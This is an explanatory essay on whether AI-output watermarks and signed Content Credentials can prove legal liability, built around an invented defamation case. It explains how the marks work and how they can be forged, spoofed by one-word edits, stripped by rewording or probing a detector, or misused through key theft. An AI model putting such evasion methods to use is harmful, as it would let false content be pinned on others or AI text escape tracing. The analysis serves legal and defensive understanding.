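# Can a forgeable mark make someone legally liable for an AI model's output?

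## What it takes to hold someone liable for a marked output

Companies that offer generative AI models ("providers") now put machine-readable marks on their models' outputs. A mark is any sign attached to an output or embedded in it to show which AI system produced or processed it. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and other providers followed in 2026, when an EU duty to mark came into force. If an output harms someone, a mark may help trace it to a model. But if outsiders can forge the mark, the provider can deny that its model produced a marked output (lawyers call this repudiation), and an enemy can plant the mark to frame a provider or a user. As recently as January 2024, Srinivasan (2024) wrote in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, that resistance to forgery might one day matter for liability, but called this speculative.

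Suppose someone posts about 300 words anonymously on a local forum, stating that a surgeon named Ruth Calder operated on two patients while drunk. The accusation is false, but her hospital suspends her over it. A newspaper has access to one AI provider's detector, the software that reports whether a mark is present, and gets a positive result for the post. Calder sues the provider, which answers that its model never wrote the post and that somebody forged the mark. In a variant, the accusation reaches the hospital as a PDF letter, and the mark is a signed note inside the file.

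Calder's claim rests on a chain of facts, and the provider has to break only one link:

1. The mark is present in the post.
2. The provider's key made the mark.
3. The key was under the provider's control at the time.
4. The model produced this content, and not an earlier version that somebody has since altered.
5. A particular person prompted the text or published it.
6. The law makes the provider, or that person, answerable for it.

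A positive detector result is evidence that the mark is present and weaker evidence that the provider's key made it. It is only weak evidence that the words are still the ones the model wrote, and it gives no information about who held the key, who typed the prompt or who owes damages.

### Four ways to tie a text to a model

Signed metadata is a digitally signed statement about a file's origin, attached to the file. The provider signs it with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA, is the main standard for images, video, audio and documents. The check is exact, but a screenshot or a change of format can remove the statement, and a forum post has no file to attach it to.

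For plain text, providers therefore use a statistical watermark, a pattern in the words themselves. A language model often has several acceptable candidates for the next word, and a secret key determines which one it picks. A detector with the same key scores how closely a passage matches the choices the key would have produced. The more free choices a passage contains, the stronger the evidence can be, so short or formulaic passages give little.

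The provider's own logs are another source. If the company stores everything its model writes, it can search for the disputed post or something close to it. Srinivasan points out that this would reduce privacy, since the company would have to keep all outputs indefinitely. For Calder, a log has a large advantage over any mark because it may record the account behind the request. The drawback is that the defendant holds the log.

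The last method is guessing from writing style. Commercial AI detectors look for phrasing typical of machines and need neither a key nor the provider's help. OpenAI withdrew a tool of this kind in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Even with a good one, Calder could learn only that the post reads like AI text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) attributes part of the public confusion about watermarks to people who assume watermark detectors are as unreliable as style detectors, though a watermark detector has the much narrower task of checking whether the signal of one specific key is present.

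A keyed mark is one made with a secret key, so signed metadata and most statistical watermarks are both keyed. They differ in who can check them. Calder can verify the signature in the PDF letter herself, but to check the forum post she needs someone who holds the secret key. In practice, that means the company she is suing or an organisation to which the company has given access. Anyone can check some watermarks with a public key, as Nemecek and colleagues note, but providers need not choose that design. Anthropic, for example, currently opens its text detector to bodies such as regulators, police, media and researchers, but does not list private claimants, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Nemecek and colleagues also conclude that someone whom a detector wrongly flags can contest the finding only through the tools of the company that produced it.

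### Where the mark stops helping

Even the presence of a mark can be disputed. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of Google's SynthID-Text watermark on two freely downloadable models, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. At 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly the length of the post about Calder, the detector found 56 to 59 percent of the marked prose. The detectors that companies run may do better, but nobody outside can measure them. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose that a detector should be able to return "inconclusive" as well as yes or no. Short personal attacks are the kind of text that would get that result. In their simulation, with one token in ten replaced, about two-thirds of marked texts of 200 tokens were inconclusive.

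*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) lists two explanations for a high watermark score besides the obvious one, that the provider's model wrote the post. A different model may have written it after picking up traces of the watermark by training on the first model's outputs, or somebody may have imitated the pattern on purpose, perhaps without ever having the provider's key.

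Even when the provider's key made the mark, a thief may have been using it, which security engineers call key compromise. The thief's marks can be identical to real ones, so examining the post or the PDF cannot show who used the key. The evidence is in the provider's records of who had access to the key and when. Nemecek and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot see how many keys a provider has, who holds them or how often it replaces them, and that no independent auditor has access to this information either.

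A valid watermark can also remain on content that someone has changed. If the model wrote a fair summary of an inquiry that found no evidence that Calder drank at work, and the poster deleted the word "no", the meaning would be reversed, but the watermark would survive because the model generated almost every remaining word. Signed metadata handles this better, because a change to the signed content makes the check fail, but a provider may sign a file that its system only converted or touched up. For images, *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes forgeries in which a valid watermark from one image ends up on an unrelated picture, and proposes storing a compact description of the original image inside the mark so that the mismatch can be detected.

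A mark also does not identify a person. Delbianco and colleagues state that a positive result leaves open who submitted, edited or endorsed a text. A provider could go further by embedding an account number in the watermark, or by giving each customer a separate key and checking which key matches the text. *PURA* (2026), which describes one such scheme, recommends against putting personal information in the mark by default and cautions against punishing anyone based on a watermark alone. Even an account number would identify only an account, and Calder would still have to show who was using it.

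A mark helps least with the legal link. In a July ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) listed what a defamation claim requires in Delaware: a statement of defamatory character, publication to a third party, reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. Robert Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's AI tools accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google asked the court to dismiss the case on grounds of damages, publication and fault. It did not seek dismissal on the ground that its tools hadn't produced the words, so even an unforgeable mark would not have resolved the issues in dispute. The judge let the case go ahead, which means only that Starbuck might be able to prove his claim.

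Fault is the hardest of these to prove for a claimant who is a public figure. American law requires such a claimant to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams explains that when the defendant is a company, the claimant must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication had that state of mind. With a chatbot, it is not clear who those individuals are. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may look instead at whether the company designed the model recklessly or failed to correct false statements after a warning. In Calder's case, the warning would have to come before the post, and a mark is not evidence that anyone gave one.

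An earlier case shows that a provider can avoid liability even when its model clearly produced the output. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and no watermark was needed to establish where the claim came from. A Georgia court found for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination*, 2025). Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists publication and the effect of disclaimers among the questions the judgment raises. The law firm Benesch says that when a chatbot writes something defamatory in answer to a prompt, the publisher could be the platform, the user or no one. Calder is better placed than Walters in one respect, since someone did put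 the output in front of the public, but the provider will argue that this was the anonymous poster.

### Forgery, removal and false positives

Three different things can go wrong with a mark, and arguments about liability often run them together. They hurt different people.

Forgery, also called spoofing, means making content pass as marked by a model that did not produce it. Wang and colleagues hold that the model's owner bears the harm, because a forger can pin harmful content on the model. Forgery can also harm a user, if the mark identifies their account, or a photographer whose genuine picture now appears to be AI-made. In the invented case, Calder is an indirect victim, because if forgery is known to be feasible, a provider whose model really did write the post can still plead forgery. Wang and colleagues add that most detectors treat a failed forgery as ordinary unmarked content, so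 the owner never learns of the attempt. A provider that kept a record of attempted forgeries could show it to a judge, rather than argue only that forgery is possible.

Removal means destroying a genuine mark so that the detector no longer finds it. It harms whoever wants to trace the output. If the poster had thoroughly reworded the text before posting it, Calder would have had no positive result and probably no case against this provider. Removal doesn't support the provider's defence here, because the mark is present.

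A false positive occurs when a detector finds a mark that no one placed and no one tried to fake. It harms honest writers, and also a provider that is blamed for text someone else wrote. Designers can make the rate very low for text that has no connection with the key, a guarantee cryptographers call soundness. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) warns that soundness does not protect an honest user whose text still correlates with the key; a person who reworks a chatbot's answer might be an example. Soundness also gives no protection against a forger, who deliberately produces a pattern that would almost never occur by chance, so a provider can truthfully report one false positive in a million even if its mark is easy to forge.

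### How much proof, and from whom

The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the court of a disputed fact. The party that carries it loses on that fact if the evidence is evenly balanced. In most civil cases the claimant carries it for each part of the claim, so Calder would have to persuade the court that the model wrote the post, and the provider would not have to prove a forgery.

The standard of proof she must meet depends on the kind of case. In the United States, the usual civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and Justice Kavanaugh (2025) confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* that anything stricter is an exception. One exception is actual malice, which a public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If prosecutors charged the poster with a crime, they would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a plausible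 claim that the mark was forged could be enough to defeat the case.

A detector's error rate alone does not show whether any of these standards is met. If a detector finds 60 percent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked ones, then in a set of 10,000 forum posts, 100 of them marked, it flags 60 marked posts and 99 unmarked ones. The probability that a flagged post is marked is only 38 percent, which falls short of more likely than not. If 2,000 of the posts are marked, the detector flags 1,200 of them and 80 unmarked ones, and the probability rises to 94 percent. This is why Delbianco and colleagues insist that a detector report must never present its score as the probability that AI wrote the text. Both probabilities also assume that nobody forged a mark.

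Admissibility is whether the judge or jury may consider an item of evidence at all, and weight is how far they believe it. The American test of authenticity is lenient. Under Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011), a party needs only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) treats emails, texts and social media posts under the same rule. How hard an item is to authenticate depends on what the party claims it is. Calder can easily authenticate a printout as the post that appeared on the forum, but to authenticate it as the output of the provider's model she needs the detector result or something like it. Even if the court admits that result, the provider can still argue that it deserves little weight.

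A rebuttable presumption could change Calder's position a good deal. Under such a rule, a court takes a fact as true until the other side brings evidence against it. Defamation law already uses presumptions. Adams cites a federal ruling that a claimant need not show that anyone read an article in a circulated periodical, because the court presumes publication. Under a similar rule for marks, a court would presume that a text with a provider's mark came from that provider's model. Calder would then have to prove only that the mark was there, and the provider would have to produce evidence of forgery, such as access records for its keys or traces of a break-in. Without the rule, she must rebut the forgery story herself, though the provider holds nearly all the evidence about the keys. The applicable law decides which side has the burden of proof, whatever the watermark's properties. Delbianco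 and colleagues make this point about detection statistics.

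## How signed metadata and statistical watermarks are made and checked

The PDF letter is the easier of the two documents in Calder's case to check. It carries a digital signature, a technique that web browsers and PDF software have used for decades, and she can test it with a free tool. The forum post is marked only by a pattern in its wording. Detecting that pattern requires a secret key and produces a score that somebody has to interpret.

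### How a provider signs a file

Cryptographers call the provider's secret signing key the private key, and the matching key that it publishes the public key. Signing combines the private key with a message m to produce a signature σ:

σ = Sign(private key, m)

Anyone can then run a second procedure, Verify(public key, m, σ), which returns yes or no. It returns no if even one character of m is different. Much of a signature's value as evidence comes from the fact that the public key lets people check signatures but not make them.

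The other tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file of any size. Identical copies of a file give the same string, but changing one comma changes the string completely. C2PA uses standard hashes such as SHA2-256, which outputs 256 bits, and considers it practically impossible that two different files will have the same hash.

Content Credentials put the two together in a structure that C2PA calls a manifest. Suppose the provider's chatbot wrote the letter about Calder and saved it as a PDF. On the design that C2PA (2025) describes, the provider's software would go through roughly these steps:

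1. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space that the manifest itself will occupy. C2PA calls this a hard binding, and every manifest must have one.
2. It writes a set of statements about the file, or assertions. One of them must list what the software did, for example "created" or "edited", and a field in it can identify the work of an AI system.
3. It lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a record called the claim, and signs the claim with the provider's private key. One of the assertions contains the hash of the file, so this single signature protects the file as well as the statements.
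4. It attaches a certificate. This is a statement by an outside organisation, a certificate authority, that the public key belongs to the provider. The authority signs it with a key of its own.
5. It can ask a timestamping authority to sign the claim too, together with the time. That shows that the file and its manifest existed at that moment, and it keeps the signature usable after the certificate expires.
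6. It embeds the manifest in the PDF.

To check the letter, Calder uploads it to a public verification website. The site recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, then checks the signature with the public key from the certificate. It also checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's Trust List, because anyone can generate a key pair and write a certificate with the provider's name in it.

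For this reason C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes "valid" from "trusted" results. A valid result means nobody has altered the file or the manifest since the signing, and a trusted result means the signer also passes the Trust List check. If the letter were valid but not trusted, Calder could prove that somebody signed it but would have little evidence of who. A genuine letter might give the same result, since C2PA opened its product testing programme only in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by mid-May 2026.

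A trusted result is strong evidence that the provider's key signed this statement about this file and that neither has changed since, but it is no evidence that the statement is true. C2PA gives the example of a camera pointed at a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, and the viewer takes the picture for a real event. Similarly, someone could type the accusation against Calder themselves and ask the chatbot to turn it into a PDF, which would then carry a genuine signature. Whether the manifest describes the file as created or merely converted depends on how carefully the provider's software records its own work. Some credentials don't specify which. For example, the one that Anthropic attaches to files signals only that Claude processed them.

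The signer in this system is also a product rather than a person. Version 2.0 of the C2PA standard narrowed the core specification to the software or hardware that does the signing, and left the identity of people and organisations to optional additions.

Forging the signature without using the provider's systems would require breaking the underlying mathematics. It is easier to steal the private key, misuse the signing software, or get a signing key from an authority that should have refused it. C2PA lists all three as threats, and the resulting signature can pass every check.

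The standard has a partial remedy for manifests lost to a screenshot or a change of format. The provider can store a copy of the manifest online and either put a watermark in the image that points to it or record a fingerprint (a value computed from the pixels) that others can use to look it up. But the hash in the stored manifest no longer matches a re-saved file, so only the watermark or fingerprint connects the picture to the manifest. A credential recovered through a watermark is therefore about as reliable as the watermark, and C2PA acknowledges that watermarks "can in some cases be removed or spoofed".

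Plain text is even harder to sign. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA published in December 2025, added a way to embed a manifest in unstructured text using invisible characters. A forum post could in principle carry a signature this way, but a website that removes unusual characters would delete it, and the hash would no longer match if someone copied only three of the post's five paragraphs.

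### How a secret key gets into the words

A statistical watermark survives copying because it consists of the words themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposed the green list, which is the easiest version to follow.

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 or more, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To add a watermark, the software changes the probabilities just before each pick. It feeds the secret key and the preceding token (or several) into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses that output to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes every green token somewhat more likely. It draws up new lists for each token.

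The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies the odds of that token against a red one by e^δ. To borrow an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the choice is between "overcast" and "grey". If the two are equally likely, only "overcast" is green, and δ is 2, then the probability of "overcast" rises from 50 to 88 percent. But if a red word starts with a probability of 99.9 percent, its probability falls only to 99.3 percent. The watermark is therefore strongest in passages where the model often has more than one likely next token.

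The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each token, counts the tokens that are on their list, and compares the count with what chance would give. If the text has T tokens, the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, and g tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, chance gives 100 green tokens, plus or minus about 7. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40/√50 ≈ 5.7. The probability of getting at least that many green tokens by chance is about 8 in a billion.

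Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark when z is above 4, which should happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. They tested this on 200-token texts from a small open model. With δ at 2 and half the vocabulary green, marked texts had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of the marked texts with no false positives. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had little freedom in choosing tokens, for example because it was repeating a memorised passage. One such text had a z below zero, meaning it had fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

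For Calder, the important point is that the figure of one in a hundred million assumes the writer knew nothing of the rule behind the lists. It is the probability of seeing so many green tokens if the writer had neither access to the key nor any marked text from which to learn the pattern. A high score is a good reason to reject that assumption, but it does not show whether the model wrote the text, a thief used the key or somebody imitated the pattern. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that an outsider can discover parts of the lists by observation when they depend on only one preceding token. A provider can therefore accept the figure and still argue that the mark was forged.

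The figure of 8 in a billion also depends on two smaller assumptions. The first is that each token is a separate coin toss, but people repeat themselves. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once. The second assumption is that the detector tries only one key. With 100 keys, the chance that an innocent text matches at least one can be up to 100 times as high, so 8 in a billion could become 8 in 10 million. That would still be strong evidence against luck, but an expert witness would need to know the number of keys to say so.

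### SynthID-Text and Claude's version of it

The green list changes how often the model uses each word in a given context, and a strong setting can make the writing worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google method that avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness, which keeps the model's probabilities the same on average.

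In Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, the software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to assign each possible next token a 0 or a 1, with a new assignment for each round of a knockout tournament. The software draws the contestants according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It then pairs them off, and the token with the higher number in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. A tournament of three rounds starts with eight contestants, and the last one left becomes the next token. The researchers generally use 30 rounds.

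A single round with two equally likely words, "overcast" and "grey", shows why this doesn't change how often each word appears on average. Half the time the software draws the same word twice and keeps it. The other half of the time it draws one of each. If "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins all of those mixed draws, so it is chosen three times in four overall. Different preceding words may reverse the numbers and favour "grey", so over many seeds each word still appears half the time.

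The detector recomputes the numbers and averages them over all the tokens and rounds. Ordinary text should average 0.5. For marked text, the expected value in the first round is

1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

where each p is the model's probability for one possible next token, and 1 − Σp² is the chance that two draws give different tokens. With two equally likely words this comes to 0.625. If the model is 99 percent sure of one word, it is only 0.505, and on the evidence of that round a detector would need roughly 600 times as many such tokens to reach the same confidence. Further rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before.

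The false positive rate of such a detector may also come from testing, whereas anyone with the key can work out the green-list test's z score and its probability by hand. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which accompanied the method's public release, tells developers to train a detector for their own key and recommends using at least 10,000 sample texts. A lawyer can then ask whether the texts used to test the detector resembled the one in dispute. Hugging Face also allows several models to share a key if they divide text into tokens in the same way. A positive result for a shared key points to a group of models, any of which could have written the text.

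Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published the exact settings, so outsiders cannot calculate the error rates.

A statistical watermark gives stronger evidence in longer text. Every's explainer includes a made-up 55-word paragraph with eight places where another word would have done about as well. In the watermarked version, seven of those eight words match the key. If each word had an even chance of matching, an unmarked paragraph would get seven or more matches about 3.5 percent of the time. At the same density, a 300-word post like the one about Calder would have about 44 free choices, and the probability of 38 or more matching by chance would be about one in two million. The real figures for Claude may be quite different, but the effect of length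 will be much the same.

How much watermarking a text can carry also depends on its content. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect the choice. The same is true of the names, dates and places in an accusation. Code has less watermarking than most prose because changing a term can break it, though comments can still carry the pattern.

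When someone asks Claude only to correct the grammar of their own text, the watermark is limited to the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. This suits the provider, because texts to which its model contributed little mostly go unmarked. Translation is an exception, because the model chooses every word. If the poster wrote the attack on Calder in Spanish and had a chatbot translate it into English, the post would carry a full-strength watermark even though the accusation was the poster's own. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

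Lightly edited text will probably keep enough of the mark to detect. Anthropic warns, however, that several older Claude models may not carry the text watermark reliably when a developer changes certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the model varies its choice of words. The mark stays in place when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. A positive result would therefore point Calder to the company that made the model, which might not be the company that ran it for the poster.

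Anthropic describes the check's result as a probability that Claude generated the text. As with the 10,000 forum posts in the earlier example, calculating that probability from a score requires an estimate of how many comparable texts Claude writes. It also requires an estimate of how many people are forging Claude's mark.

### Who can check a mark, and who can copy it

Cryptographers have two ways to protect a message against tampering, and the difference between them explains much of the trouble with using watermarks as evidence. A message authentication code, or MAC, uses one secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. A digital signature also protects against tampering, but it uses the two separate keys described earlier.

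Suppose a bank and a customer share a MAC key, and the bank receives a payment order with a correct tag. The bank can be confident that the order came from the customer, because only the two of them have the key and the bank knows it did not write the order itself. But if the customer denies the order, a judge cannot tell from the tag which of them made it, since anyone who can check a tag can also produce one. With a digital signature, the bank has only the customer's public key, which lets it check the order but not sign it. The customer can still claim that somebody stole the private key, but not that the bank made the signature with the key it uses for checking.

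As with the MAC, anyone who has the secret key to a statistical watermark can both check for the mark and forge it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simplified scheme in which the green list never changes and the secret key is the list itself. Anyone who has the list can count the green words in a text or write a new text full of them. Lists that change with every token are harder to work with, but a computer with the key can do both tasks easily. Hugging Face tells developers to keep the settings of SynthID Text private because otherwise "your watermark may be replicable by others".

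A watermark is weaker than a MAC in two respects. A MAC covers the exact message, whereas a watermark has to tolerate small changes to survive ordinary editing. A well-designed MAC also reveals nothing useful about its key, however many tagged messages an outsider collects. Every text the provider releases, however, shows the watermark's tendency to favour certain words, which makes forgery possible without the key. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing among the limitations of watermarks like theirs.

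Providers respond by restricting access to their detectors. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, observes that most people cannot test a text for Claude's mark. Anthropic does let anyone check a file for its Content Credentials. A company can let outsiders submit texts without giving them the key, but they then receive only a yes or no and cannot repeat the test independently. Kirchenbauer and colleagues advise companies that do this to watch for people who submit many slight variations of the same passage, since the answers could help them remove the mark.

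The positive result in Calder's case came from the provider's own detector and goes against the provider's interest, so the company would find it awkward to argue that its tool is unreliable. A negative result would carry much less weight in court, because Calder could not tell whether the company had used the right key or had set the threshold so high that few posts of this length would reach it.

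A court could order the company to give the key to an independent expert, who could repeat the test while bound to secrecy. If the company had published a hash of each key when it first used it, the expert could also confirm that the company had handed over the right key. But the test would show only that the text fits the key, not who used the key, and the expert would then also be able to forge the mark.

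The signed letter doesn't have this problem, because Calder, the newspaper and the judge check it with a public key that doesn't let them sign anything. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that also use separate keys for marking and checking, and that meet formal definitions of unforgeability, but SynthID-Text is not one of them.

The table compares Content Credentials with a secret-key text watermark of the kind that Google and Anthropic use.

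| | Signed metadata | Statistical watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | The exact file, the statement about its origin, and the signer's certificate | How well the choice of words fits a secret key |
| Who can check | Anyone, with the public key | The holder of the secret key, or someone with access to that holder's detector |
| Error rate | Practically no accidental matches; a genuine file fails after any change to the signed content | Depends on the threshold: about 3 false positives in 100,000 for a green-list score above 4, if the writer knew nothing of the key or of marked text; more misses in short, factual or heavily edited text |
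| What survives copying | An exact copy of the file keeps the mark; a screenshot or an export that drops metadata loses it | Copied and lightly edited text usually keeps the mark; a complete rewrite loses it |
| What a forger needs | The private key, misuse of the provider's signing software, or a wrongly issued certificate | The secret key, or enough knowledge of the pattern to imitate it |

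## What the mathematical proofs say about forgery

Without the provider's secret key, a forger has to imitate the watermark from whatever they can observe. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks for which they can prove that such imitation almost never works. Every such proof assumes limits on what the attacker can see and do, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who exceeds them. A lawyer who relies on one therefore needs to know what those limits are.

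### Four guarantees and their attackers

In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Huijia Lin, Kameron Shahabi and Min Jae Song define four guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the attacker has | What the attacker almost never manages to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | No key, no marked text and no chance to try the detector | Write a text that the detector flags |
| Robustness | Marked outputs from the model, on any prompts they like, and use of the detector | Edit a genuine output lightly so that the detector misses it |
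| Unforgeability | The same as for robustness | Write a text that is far from every genuine output they have seen but that the detector flags |
| Recoverability | The same as for robustness | Edit a genuine output lightly so that the checker can't reconstruct the original wording |

If the scheme has a public checking key, the attacker gets that key as well, except under soundness.

In Calder's case, soundness protects the provider from being blamed for text that carries the mark by chance. Robustness protects Calder, because the poster can't escape detection by swapping a few words. Unforgeability protects the provider from people who want to frame it, but also weakens any claim by the provider that it was framed.

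Soundness assumes by far the weakest attacker. Lin and colleagues explain that this suited the original purpose of watermarks, to tell AI text from the writing of honest people who know nothing about the key. A company that only wants to keep its own model's outputs out of its training data can also tolerate a few mistakes. But using a watermark to blame someone for a harmful text gives people a reason to cheat.

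### Why a low false positive rate does not stop a forger

The limits of a false positive rate follow from its formal definition. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research, state it as a condition that must hold for every fixed text x:

Pr[Detect(x) = yes] ≤ ε

The probability comes from the key, which the provider's software draws at random, while the text x is fixed independently of the key. A forger chooses x to match marked outputs they have already seen, so x depends on the key and the limit ε doesn't apply.

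A low false positive rate is not evidence that a watermark is hard to forge. Suppose the provider's model ended every output with the same secret ten-digit number, and the detector looked for that number. An unrelated text would have a one in ten billion chance of ending with it, but anyone who had seen a single output could copy the number onto a libelous text in a few seconds. Real watermarks hide their pattern much better than this.

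Undetectability means that nobody without the key can tell the outputs of the watermarked model from those of the same model without a watermark. This preserves the quality of the writing and keeps outsiders from learning the key, but it does not stop a forger from moving a watermark to an unrelated picture. According to Wang and colleagues, that takes only one marked image and a substitute model.

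### One word that reverses the meaning

Under the most natural definition of unforgeability, nobody without the key can produce a flagged text unless the model wrote it word for word. Digital signatures meet this strict standard, but Zhao and colleagues observe that a robust watermark cannot.

The earlier example of an inquiry summary that loses a single word shows why. Suppose the summary includes the sentence "The inquiry found that Dr Calder was not drunk during either operation" and, like the text in the previous section, has 200 tokens, 140 of them green, and a green-list score of 5.7. The poster deletes "not". If each list depends only on the preceding token, the deletion removes one token and changes the list for the next one. At worst, the text loses two green tokens, which leaves 138 out of 199 and a score of 5.5. That is still above the suggested threshold of 4, so the detector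 flags the text.

Better engineering could not remove this weakness, because the detector counts tokens regardless of their meaning. If it tolerates a corrected typo, it also tolerates the loss of "not". *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) calls such edits piggyback spoofing and shows that they get easier as a watermark gets more robust, because the forger can insert more harmful words before the mark disappears. They also need only one request to the model, whereas earlier forgery methods usually needed millions of marked tokens.

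Zhao and colleagues suggest running two tests on the same marked text. A tolerant test would show whether AI was involved, and an exact one would be used to decide whether to blame the company. For the altered summary, the tolerant test would return yes and the exact one no, which is the right result for the provider. But if the model had written the accusation and the poster had only moved a comma, the exact test would again return no, and Calder would lose evidence she ought to have. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) takes a related approach, mixing a robust signal and a fragile one into every token. If only the robust signal is left, somebody has probably changed the text, but neither signal shows the original wording.

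### What a perfect record would do

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, imagine the evidence a court would ideally have, a permanent ledger of every prompt users sent to a model and every response it gave. A fixed rule decides which texts in the ledger count as the provider's. Each text either satisfies the rule or doesn't, so there are no scores or thresholds to dispute. They call a watermark faithful if its detector almost always gives the same result as the ledger would, without access to the ledger.

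Providers have several reasons not to keep such a log. It would expose them to liability if private conversations leaked, and it would add to their duties under data protection law. For some business products, providers promise to store nothing. If the public checked texts against the log, the provider would also have to share a file that grew with every conversation.

Even a complete ledger could mislead a court, because a user can tell the model to copy any text, and the ledger will record it as a model output. Song and Shahabi therefore require a rule that rejects text somebody could have fixed in advance. For ordinary language models, their rule counts a passage only if the model had enough freedom in choosing the words. If the poster wrote the attack on Calder and had a chatbot repeat it, the ideal record would not attribute it to the provider. A court still might, since the provider's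 computers did output the words.

The same paper describes a watermark that uses digital signatures. The model writes a block of text, the software signs that block with a private key, and the model writes the next block so that its wording carries the signature as a hidden message. Anyone with the public key can check the text by extracting the signature from the second block and testing it against the first. Even a forger who knows every detail of the checking software can't produce a pair of blocks that passes this check unless the first block appeared word for word in a genuine output.

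This design makes the mark less robust. The second block can survive some changes because the hidden message includes a margin for errors, but the check fails if even one character in the first block changes. If that block contained the sentence about the inquiry, deleting "not" would destroy the mark, and so would correcting the spelling of Calder's name. Song and Shahabi call this level of robustness unsatisfactory and conjectured that cryptographers could build a signature that tolerates small changes. About ten weeks later, they published one with Lin.

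### From "identical" to "close"

Lin and colleagues avoid the conflict by changing the definition of a forgery. A lightly edited output no longer counts as one. What they require is that, for any text t an attacker produces,

the detector flags t ⟺ t is close to some output y that the attacker received from the model

If the detector flags a text exactly when it is close to a genuine output, the mark is robust, because every such text gets flagged, and unforgeable, because no other text does.

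The proofs use Hamming distance to measure closeness. This is the number of positions at which two strings of the same length differ, so "cold" and "cord" have a distance of one. The designer sets a limit on the share of positions that may differ. With a limit of 5 percent, a block of 1,000 bits would count as close to the original if no more than 50 bits had changed.

An ordinary hash can't measure this, because changing one comma gives a completely different result. The construction uses a property-preserving hash instead. From two such hashes, a checker can work out whether the underlying texts are close. The software marks a text as follows:

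1. The model writes the first block normally.
2. The software computes a property-preserving hash of the block and signs the hash with the private key.
3. The model writes the next block so that its wording carries both the hash and the signature.
4. The software signs the new block in the same way, and continues until the text is complete.

The checker extracts the hidden message from a block, verifies the signature on the hash, and compares that hash with a hash of the preceding block in the disputed text.

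The proof that this scheme resists forgery supposes that a forger produces a block far from everything the model wrote, with a hidden message that passes the check. If the signature in the message is new, the forger has broken an ordinary digital signature. If the forger copied it from a genuine output, they have found two texts that are far apart but that the hash treats as close, which breaks the hash. As long as the signature and the hash are secure, both cases have negligible probability.

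An unforgeable mark would also rule out one of Tamim and Khan's alternative explanations for a high score, that another model learned the pattern during training. Lin and colleagues note that any of that model's text that passed the check would have to be close to something the marked model had written.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers only substitutions. If the poster changes "was not drunk" to "was very drunk", and "not" and "very" take up the same number of tokens, every other word keeps its position. The text is still close to the original and the mark survives. The accusation is false and the model never made it, but the change doesn't count as forgery under the theorem's definition.

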